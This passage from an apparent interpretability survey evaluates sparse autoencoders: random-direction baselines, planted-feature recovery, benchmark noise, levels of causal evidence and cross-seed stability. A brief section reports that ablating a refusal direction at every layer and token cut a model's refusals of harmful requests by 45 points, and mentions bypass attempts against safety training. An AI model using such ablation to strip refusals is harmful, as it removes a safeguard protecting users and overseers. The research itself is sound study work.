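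The frozen encoder is therefore the closest counterpart to Bolukbasi's random directions, and it did much worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The trained SAE averaged 0.90, and since scores can't exceed 1, at least two thirds of its latents must have scored above 0.7. Scores above 0.7 are thus at least twice as common among trained latents as among latents with random encoders. This is some evidence that a readable latent reflects training, though it is weak evidence for any single latent.

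The test was also easy. The scoring model saw 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random passages that did not. A description that is much too broad can still separate those two groups, as we would expect from the earlier sanity checks on explanation scores.

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, the remaining part has length 0.6 and can point anywhere at right angles to that starting point. The latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any latent's starting direction. This shows that the decoder can't represent a feature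 exactly, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 has still learned something about it.

They also tried tighter restrictions. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. A latent under this restriction can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature. The soft-frozen results therefore show that these scores don't require accurate directions, but not that random directions are enough.

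Other tests do separate learned directions from random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* tested whether swapping only a few latents could make GPT-2 small behave as if a sentence about Mary and John contained a different name. SAEs trained on such sentences did this much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen random directions. But SAEs trained the usual way, on general text, did only about as well as the frozen ones.

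*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared directions from 15 dictionaries with random directions of the same length. All 15 steered the model better than the random directions, which scored 13.4%, but 13 did worse than a direction obtained by subtracting one average activation from another. The comparison also depended on steering strength, because random directions reached 48% with stronger steering.

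### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so these tests cannot show whether an SAE found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

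When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. The features they recovered were almost entirely the most common ones.

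A dictionary of wrong directions can reconstruct well if it is large enough, which is also why 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the two correct ones in the earlier example with two clusters. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating the search on what remains, for 20 steps in total, would account for most of the vector even if none of the directions were correct features.

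The TopK result shows that SAEs can find the right dictionary, at least in a simple setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on active latents for each vector, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. They doubt that the advantage carries over to real networks, because on Gemma's activations the frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained one. A researcher who can measure only reconstruction still couldn't tell which dictionary is better, since in the realistic version the dictionary that recovered 43% of the features had the same explained variance as those that recovered under a tenth.

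Recovery also depends heavily on the artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features were correlated, and some specific features could be active only when a more general one was. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because, they argue, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. This test is harder than the smaller one in some ways, but its features overlap less. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour was about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.36 for random directions in the smaller test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as theirs.

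SAEs did better on this benchmark but still fell short. The latents of the best type, Matryoshka, detected their best-matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the information was available in the activations. SAEs that choose their latents one at a time, by a procedure called matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs reconstructed better but recovered even less well. They conclude that matching pursuit uses the overlap to fit the activations without learning the features.

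These results are a best case, because every planted feature is a straight direction and none is a curve.

### Which scores can be trusted

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its scores. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how large a gap between two single runs has to be to reflect more than the choice of seed.

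| Score | Average | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, five latents | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.72 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Editing, both parts combined | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.09 | 0.083 |

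By this standard, one run is not enough to establish the 0.03 gap between trained and frozen SAEs on single-latent probing, but the 0.03 gap on interpretability is larger than the noise. These noise estimates cover only repeated scoring of one SAE, and retraining the SAE adds more variation. Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation across three training seeds of about 0.03 for probing and 0.05 for editing.

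The last two scores in the table measure how the accuracy of probes changes when selected latents are removed. Spurious correlation removal is meant to strip an unwanted association from a biased probe. Targeted probe perturbation is meant to damage the probe for one class and leave the probes for related classes intact. Both scores could fall as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also tested them on artificial data with known features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, and targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents did not correlate with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones. He recommends abandoning both scores.

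Sparse probing performed best. Its scores rose with the quality of the learned directions for features the dictionary could learn, but only weakly or not at all for other features. However, with 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore better at identifying bad dictionaries than at distinguishing fair ones from good ones.

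Chanin could not run this check on automated interpretability or editing, because both need concepts that people can put into words, and artificial features don't correspond to any. Readable descriptions are therefore among the least tested kinds of evidence for a unit, though they are the most common. Their scores are fairly repeatable but could still measure the wrong thing.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed. His audit is limited because its artificial data come from a benchmark he helped build and its comparisons of trained SAEs used only one language model.

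### What a good score establishes

If a description predicts a unit's activity on fresh text, the unit tracks the described property, at least in the kind of text tested. A latent is a function of the activations, so the activations must also contain some information about that property. This holds even for SAEs with random parts. One of Korznikov and colleagues' constrained SAEs had a latent for words about measurements and quantities, which is good enough for finding or flagging text that contains such words.

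A good description, like a successful probe, supports a claim near the bottom of the six-level scale on which Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features. It provides very little evidence about the latent's direction, because constraining the direction to stay near a random one hardly changes the score. Researchers need separate evidence before steering a model along that direction or claiming that the network stores the property there.

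A score is more informative when compared with controls. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines with the same data and settings as any new SAE, running the same tests on all of them with several seeds, and judging the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test. A clear gap is evidence that training contributed something the baselines lack.

Comparing an SAE with a probe trained on labelled examples can show what the SAE misses. In the chess study, probes rebuilt the board with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best SAEs, so the SAEs had missed information that was present in the activations. The probes did less well on 6 of 15 concepts of chess strategy, and the SAEs did worst on those same concepts. A low SAE score on one of them may mean that the network barely represents the concept, rather than that the SAE failed to find it.

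## Whether the network uses the unit

A network can contain information that it never uses. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case, which Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024. A single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights receives a long list of on/off inputs, few of which are on. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs approximately indicates whether both are on, and the error shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe for any pair could succeed, even though the layer is untrained and nothing uses the result.

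A trained network can use a unit to a greater or lesser degree. With sparse probes, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found some neurons that detect French text. Ablating one of these raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model probably has other ways to recognise French.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels.

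| Level | Claim | A case that reaches this level but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation helps some decoder to predict the feature | In the one-number layer, a linear readout of either feature has an R² of only 0.5 |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error | Probes trained on labels read two features whose directions the activations alone don't determine |
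| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature's direction from activations | A dictionary contains half of the features' exact directions and lacks the rest |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation | In an exact reconstruction, one latent lies along a direction that no later layer reads |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablating each of two units has the expected effect, but the account wrongly predicts the effect of changing both |
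| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to construct it | |

The case for level 1 depends on the decoder, because a ReLU readout of the same layer reaches level 2 if the features are rare.

The case for level 2 arises, for example, when two independent features lie along the two axes of a layer and both follow the same normal distribution. A probe with labels can recover each feature perfectly. But the activations form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so a method that uses only the activations can't distinguish the two axes from any other pair of perpendicular directions.

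Reaching one level does not imply reaching the levels below it. For example, a dictionary with the wrong directions can reach level 4 if it reconstructs the activations exactly, because later layers then receive the same input as before.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Levels 5 and 6 require interventions by ablation, patching or steering. Steering pushes the activation along a unit's direction by an amount the researcher chooses. Each of these interventions can miss a unit that matters, for example, when a behaviour depends on two units that are both on for inputs that show the behaviour and both off for inputs that don't.

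| Intervention on one unit | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it off where the behaviour occurs | No change | The behaviour disappears |
| Turn it on where the behaviour is absent | The behaviour appears | No change |

Ablation alone would miss both units in the middle column, and patching units on one at a time would miss both in the right-hand column. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore recommend testing in both directions.

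Language models often store the same information more than once. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, points out that a model can attend to the same information at several tokens, each with its own latents, so a behaviour removed at one token returns through another. The study uses steering instead of removal, because adding a signal works even if other units carry the same one. It acknowledges one weakness of steering, which is that it takes the model outside the states that ordinary text produces. The steering strength is also set by convention, here based on the latent's highest activation.

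### A latent that steers but barely matters

Che and Li tested how much this weakness affects a published result. In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues had found latents in Gemma 2 2B that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Steering with the "unknown" latent made the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this effect by adding the latent's direction at about twice the length of the activation, which raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%.

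They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name. A value near the top of its natural range changed the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The value from the original steering, which was higher than any the latent reached on its own, raised the share by 12 points. It is fairer to compare these two results with each other than with the original steering result, because the original steering also changed every token after the name.

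The "known" latent failed a similar test. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the alias at one token recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

For a more general test, Che and Li paired inputs that show a behaviour with similar inputs that don't, and made three measurements:

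- *Installation* copies the unit's value from an input that shows the behaviour into its partner.
- *Removal* copies the value the other way.
- *Rescue* first disrupts the behaviour by an edit in an earlier layer, then restores the unit's original value while the edit stays in place.

Installation and removal scores are the change caused by the edit divided by the natural difference between the two kinds of input, so a score of 1 means that the unit accounts for the whole difference. The rescue score is the share of the earlier edit's effect that restoring the unit reverses. Besides the two latents, Che and Li tested directions made by subtracting the average activation for known names from the average for unknown ones. They also tested a set of 147 latents that earlier work had linked to subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M.

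| Unit | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known/unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known/unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| "Unknown" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The scores for the two single latents are imprecise. Gemma declined to answer for 41 more unknown names than known ones, out of 148 each, so a score of 0.12 is a net change of five answers. All four intervals include zero. The experiment shows that neither latent accounts for most of the difference, but it can't rule out that they account for some of it.

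Gemma's direction behaves like a unit that is necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour. Llama's only partly fits the pattern of one of several units that are each sufficient. As expected for such a unit, installing it produces the behaviour and removing it does almost nothing. But restoring it after an earlier edit (rescue) should then also bring the behaviour back, and it reversed only a quarter of the edit's effect. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for edits, which would make removal and rescue understate the direction's role.

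A small effect from removing a direction at one place is also poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. Che and Li found that removing a direction for refusing harmful requests at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

A researcher can set an agreement latent to a new value by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream, or by searching for a change to the stream that makes the encoder return exactly the requested value. The search matched the requested values much more closely than adding the decoder direction did, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE encoder's output, so setting a latent to a given value doesn't specify a single intervention.

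The scores researchers use to choose latents can also be a poor guide to the latents' effects. In one comparison in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the selection coefficients were typically more than a hundred times as large as the measured effects of steering the latents by a small step.

### Variance and effect

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, which favours directions along which they vary a lot. Suppose a layer has two neurons with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that keeps the first neuron and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that later layers use.

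Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar case in GPT-2 small. At one site, a standard SAE had 593 latents clustered around the direction with the highest variance. But replacing the value along this direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token of a text.

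They instead proposed an *end-to-end* SAE, which feeds its reconstruction into the rest of the network and is trained to minimise the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones, together with the usual sparsity penalty. A variant also penalises differences between the original and the new activations in later layers. This variant had two latents where the standard SAE had 593.

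| SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs preserved the model's predictions with about half as many active latents as the standard SAE. But the plain version reproduced later activations much worse, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate activations. It therefore met level 4 but not level 6. Penalising differences in later layers largely corrected this mismatch, and in the last layers the errors were close to those of the standard SAE. The direction with 593 latents also shows why the share of a dictionary devoted to something is a poor measure of its importance to the network.

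A small component of an activation can affect a model's output more than a large one. Anthropic's 2026 report *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which finds directions by their average effect on the model's output. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation at one token would change the final-layer activations at that token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. Combining the result with the model's output weights gives one vector per vocabulary token. Moving the activation along a token's vector makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that token now or later.

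There are more token vectors than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of them could produce any activation. Shi and colleagues therefore allowed only combinations of a few vectors with positive weights. They split a concept's vector into the closest match that such a combination of 16 token vectors could produce and the remainder. They report that the closest match typically contained 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

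The researchers tested this by having the model name members of a category. When they replaced the small part with the corresponding part for another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, the other concept appeared there in 5% of trials.

Some of this contrast follows from the method, because it selects directions for their influence on the model's words and the test also measures words. The network also uses the remainder. According to the report, the model could still write fluently and parse its input with the small component suppressed, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. A component's causal importance therefore depends on the behaviour being measured. Shi and colleagues add that the models are proprietary and that they found no independent replication.

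### Latents that stay silent when their feature is present

Tests with planted features often compare only directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether the matching latents also switch on. He trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers. The network kept 22 of the features, and he trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations. He matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and then presented each feature alone 500 times.

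In a good SAE, with *k* = 4, the matched latent never switched on for 2 of the 22 features, although both directions matched almost perfectly. In a deliberately poor one, with *k* = 13, the matched latent never switched on for 17 of the 22. The abstract describes all 17 as matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and Shi and colleagues repeat this, but the body of the paper reports only one match that close among them. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of random variation, 18 features in the poor SAE had matches above 0.90, and 3 of their latents never switched on. The rate among good matches was therefore 9% to 17%, rather than 77%.

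The silent latents in the repeated experiment all arose because the network had stored two features in opposite directions, like those in the one-number layer, and one latent was the best match for both. That latent switched on for the feature it pointed towards, but its score for the other feature was negative, so it stayed at 0. Its match with the second feature looked perfect only because Bal ignored the sign, and it could never have represented that feature. If the SAE represents the second feature at all, it does so with other latents.

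Steering the activation backwards along the latent's direction raised the network's output for the second feature by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A researcher could therefore use this latent to control the second feature but not to detect it.

Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was silent. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

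### Matching evidence to claims

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung scheme to decide which claims a result supports. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next. Their example is refusal.

*Association* is the weakest evidence that the network uses a unit. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

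If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to bypass the model's safety training. Patching can show that a component is sufficient for a change, but not that it is necessary or unique. Steering shows that a direction is useful for controlling behaviour. Calling it the model's own variable for honesty or refusal requires more evidence, such as that it works across different kinds of text and affects little else.

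*Counterfactual* claims concern a single case, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it actually answered. Joshi and colleagues classify claims of necessity as counterfactual.

A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how the study assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to the rungs, and the papers may use these words more loosely.

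Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for single inputs, because a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the outputs. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed, since if later components compensate for an ablation, the result depends on whether the researcher lets them. Extending the answer to other prompts also requires a model of how the parts interact, as Joshi and colleagues say.

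### Is a causal effect enough?

A direction's causal effect on the output is informative only in comparison with the effects of other directions, because it is easy to find a direction that has some effect. Suppose a layer has two neurons, u and v, and the output rises by 3 when v rises by 1 and does not depend on u. Moving the activation a distance of 1 along (0.71, 0.71) raises the output by about 2.1, although half of that direction's squared length lies along u. Every direction that isn't at right angles to v has some effect, so if any effect were enough, infinitely many directions would count as real units. Dictionaries with random parts can also do well on editing tests.

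Using values from natural inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose u is 1 for inputs of type A and −1 for type B, v is always 0, and the output now equals v. Along the direction (u, v) = (0.71, 0.71), the activation is 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B. Patching A's value into B moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1. But without patching, the output is 0 for both types, because u doesn't affect it and v never varies.

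Suppose also that some other part of the network makes the output 1 higher for A than for B. Installation and removal along (0.71, 0.71) would then both score 1, as would rescue after an edit that makes A look exactly like B. The direction would pass all three tests even though the network never uses it. A researcher could detect the error by patching u and v separately, or by noticing that the activation (0, 1) never occurs naturally.

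Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this illusion in 2024 for activations inside MLPs, where the projection back to the residual stream discards some directions. Che and Li worked in the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely, but they caution that an activation can have a natural value along one direction and still be unnatural as a whole.

Finding no effect doesn't prove that the unit is unused either, since other units may carry the same information or the tested prompts may not require it. A unit that counts loop iterations, for example, would show an effect only in a task that depends on the count.

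The most convincing evidence that a network uses a unit comes from correctly predicting the result of a new intervention. Shi and colleagues describe a small network with 50 neurons that learned to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out that the network assigns each input a code of 5 to 7 neurons. If this is right, moving the activity for one input onto the neurons in another input's code should make the network respond as if it had received the other input. The network did so for every pair they tested.

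No comparable account exists for most units in large language models. The agreement latents come closer than the entity latents, since all three tests gave high scores on nouns that nobody had used to choose the latents. But Che and Li changed all 147 latents together, so their result supports the set as a whole. It doesn't show that each latent is a separate unit, or that no other set could have done as well.

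## Whether a network has one correct set of features

If two sets of latents work equally well, it is unclear which one belongs to the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it includes everything an explanation needs) and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a wide enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find such a set. Researchers have tested all three conditions, but mostly on SAEs, so a failed test may show a flaw in the SAE without showing that the network lacks canonical units.

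### Do different runs find the same latents?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size for GPT-2 small and found that 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching directions can be up to 46 degrees apart, but they are still much closer than random directions, which typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in this model's 768 dimensions.

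The 94% comes from two small dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, as Shi and colleagues point out. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in larger ones. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% in an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

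Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.87 for interpretability, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was 0.10. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

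SAE design explains part of the gap between 94% and 42%. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and less agreement as width grew. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of design for SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a retrained SAE contains a match, using 96 seeds in their main experiment. They call a latent stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

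| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32. It is more stable but uses almost three times as many latents per token. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

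Removing stable latents from the reconstruction also harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed more of the unstable latents because those are on less often. Descriptions of unstable latents tended to concern surface details such as fragments of words. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, but automated interpretability scores could remain high, so measuring stability can reveal a difference between trained and random networks that those scores miss.

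Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the latents are correct, because runs with the same objective share its biases. In the example of the red and blue eggs and cubes, the sparsity penalty favours one latent for each of the four whole objects, whatever the seed. Every run could find these latents even if the network computes with colour and shape separately.

Separate training runs can also agree because they started from the same point. *Archetypal* SAEs build their directions out of points taken from the data, and their designers reported that separate runs agreed more closely. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this largely to initialisation, because the archetypal runs all began with the same decoder directions. It distinguishes *stability*, where runs end close together, from *stabilisation*, where runs that begin apart converge. Only stabilisation would suggest that training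 finds something independent of its starting point, and the archetypal constraint did not make runs converge faster.

### Agreement on a subspace

Two training runs can learn completely different directions that span the same subspace. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which has no switching rule and no sparsity penalty. It multiplies an activation **x** by an encoder matrix E and the result by a decoder matrix D. For any invertible matrix A, replacing E with AE and D with DA⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, since DA⁻¹AE**x** = DE**x**. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that all the best linear autoencoders for a given sample project onto the same subspace, while the training procedure determines the coordinates within it.

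A sparsity penalty can determine the choice of coordinates only if some directions fit the data better than others. Suppose a feature's activations spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE represents them with three latents 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. If two runs differ by 60 degrees, each latent's best match has a similarity of 0.5, and a researcher would class all three as unstable. With random rotations, all three would be classed as unstable in about a quarter of pairs of runs, although every run represents the circle equally well.

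Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features generic directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every random seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a smaller subspace of activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that subspace in one run accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. But the subspace was still large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents filled about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on so large a subspace constrains an explanation much less than agreement on a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial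 data show that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, not that it produces all of them.

### Does a wider dictionary add anything new?

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by *stitching*, or inserting latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one for the same layer. An inserted latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information the narrow SAE lacks, and worsen it if it duplicates what the narrow SAE already represents, because the SAE then adds the same contribution twice.

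*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* adds latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the narrow SAE tended to reduce the squared error, and the others tended to increase it. Adding all 657 latents below the threshold cut the error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the narrow SAE (2.72) and the wide one (2.22). One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the narrow SAE had no similar latent.

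The narrow dictionary was therefore missing something, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Inserting latents also raises L0, the number of latents active per token, and part of the improvement may come from that increase. Similarity varies continuously, and the researchers chose the threshold by inspection, using 0.4 instead of 0.7 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

The fact that a narrow dictionary is incomplete also doesn't show that every dictionary is. As Leask and colleagues trained wider SAEs for GPT-2 small, the error kept falling, reaching 1.14 at their widest, which had 98,304 latents. Whether it would reach zero with even wider SAEs depends on what the remaining error consists of.

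### What the reconstruction leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residual, which is the activation minus its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained a linear map to predict the residual from the activation, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map's R² ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. A similar prediction of the residual's squared length had an R² of 70% to 95%.

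Missing latents would make the residual linearly predictable from the activation. If features have directions at right angles and the SAE lacks a latent for one of them, the residual is the part of the activation along that direction. This part is a linear function of the activation, so a linear map could predict it exactly. Mistakes that the SAE introduces, such as switching on the wrong latents, may not depend linearly on the activation.

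In one middle layer of each Gemma model, the predictable part of the SAEs' error shrank as the SAEs became wider at a similar L0, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE has yet to learn are mostly in the predictable part. New SAEs trained on each part support this, since the one trained on the unpredictable part left slightly more variance unexplained (59% compared with 54%) and had less interpretable latents. Shi and colleagues add that the split depends on using a linear predictor, so the unpredictable part may still contain some ordinary features.

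Restoring either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error to the reconstruction improved the model's next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size. A better procedure for choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and barely changed the unpredictable part.

For the layer they studied in Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

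0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317.

This gives 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million, with a floor of 18.6% that is extrapolated, not proven. One possible cause of the floor is that activations contain a dense component that no short list of active latents can describe. Shi and colleagues report a control by Gao and colleagues that fits this explanation. Widening an SAE tenfold reduced the part of the error that depends on width by only about 9% on random Gaussian data, which have no sparse structure, compared with 45% on GPT-2 small.

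Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter", but they use the name for three different quantities, which Shi and colleagues separate:

| Quantity | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | up to 35% |
| Influence on the output that passes through residuals | A model with 18 layers | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about three quarters |

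The 39% is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that pass through at least one residual node. These paths come from graphs that trace how latents influence one another and the output, with extra nodes for the residuals. The last figure reflects the researchers' judgement of their explanations. None of the three figures can be converted into another, so the fact that a dictionary explains 65% of variance does not mean it explains 65% of what the model does.

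### Do latents have parts?

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents. It used an average of four of them to reconstruct each direction, and it explained 55% of the directions' variance.

Many of the decompositions made sense. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked that latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which suggests that latents in wide SAEs are partly combinations of latents in narrow ones.

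Chance can't account for the 55%, because four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would cover only about 6% of a random vector's squared length in 768 dimensions. But 45% of the variance is still unexplained, and it might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-latent may also mark the centre of a cluster of similar latents, which would make it an average of them and not a part of each. The Android latent's parts included Californian cities, which looks more like a statistical association than a component of the concept.

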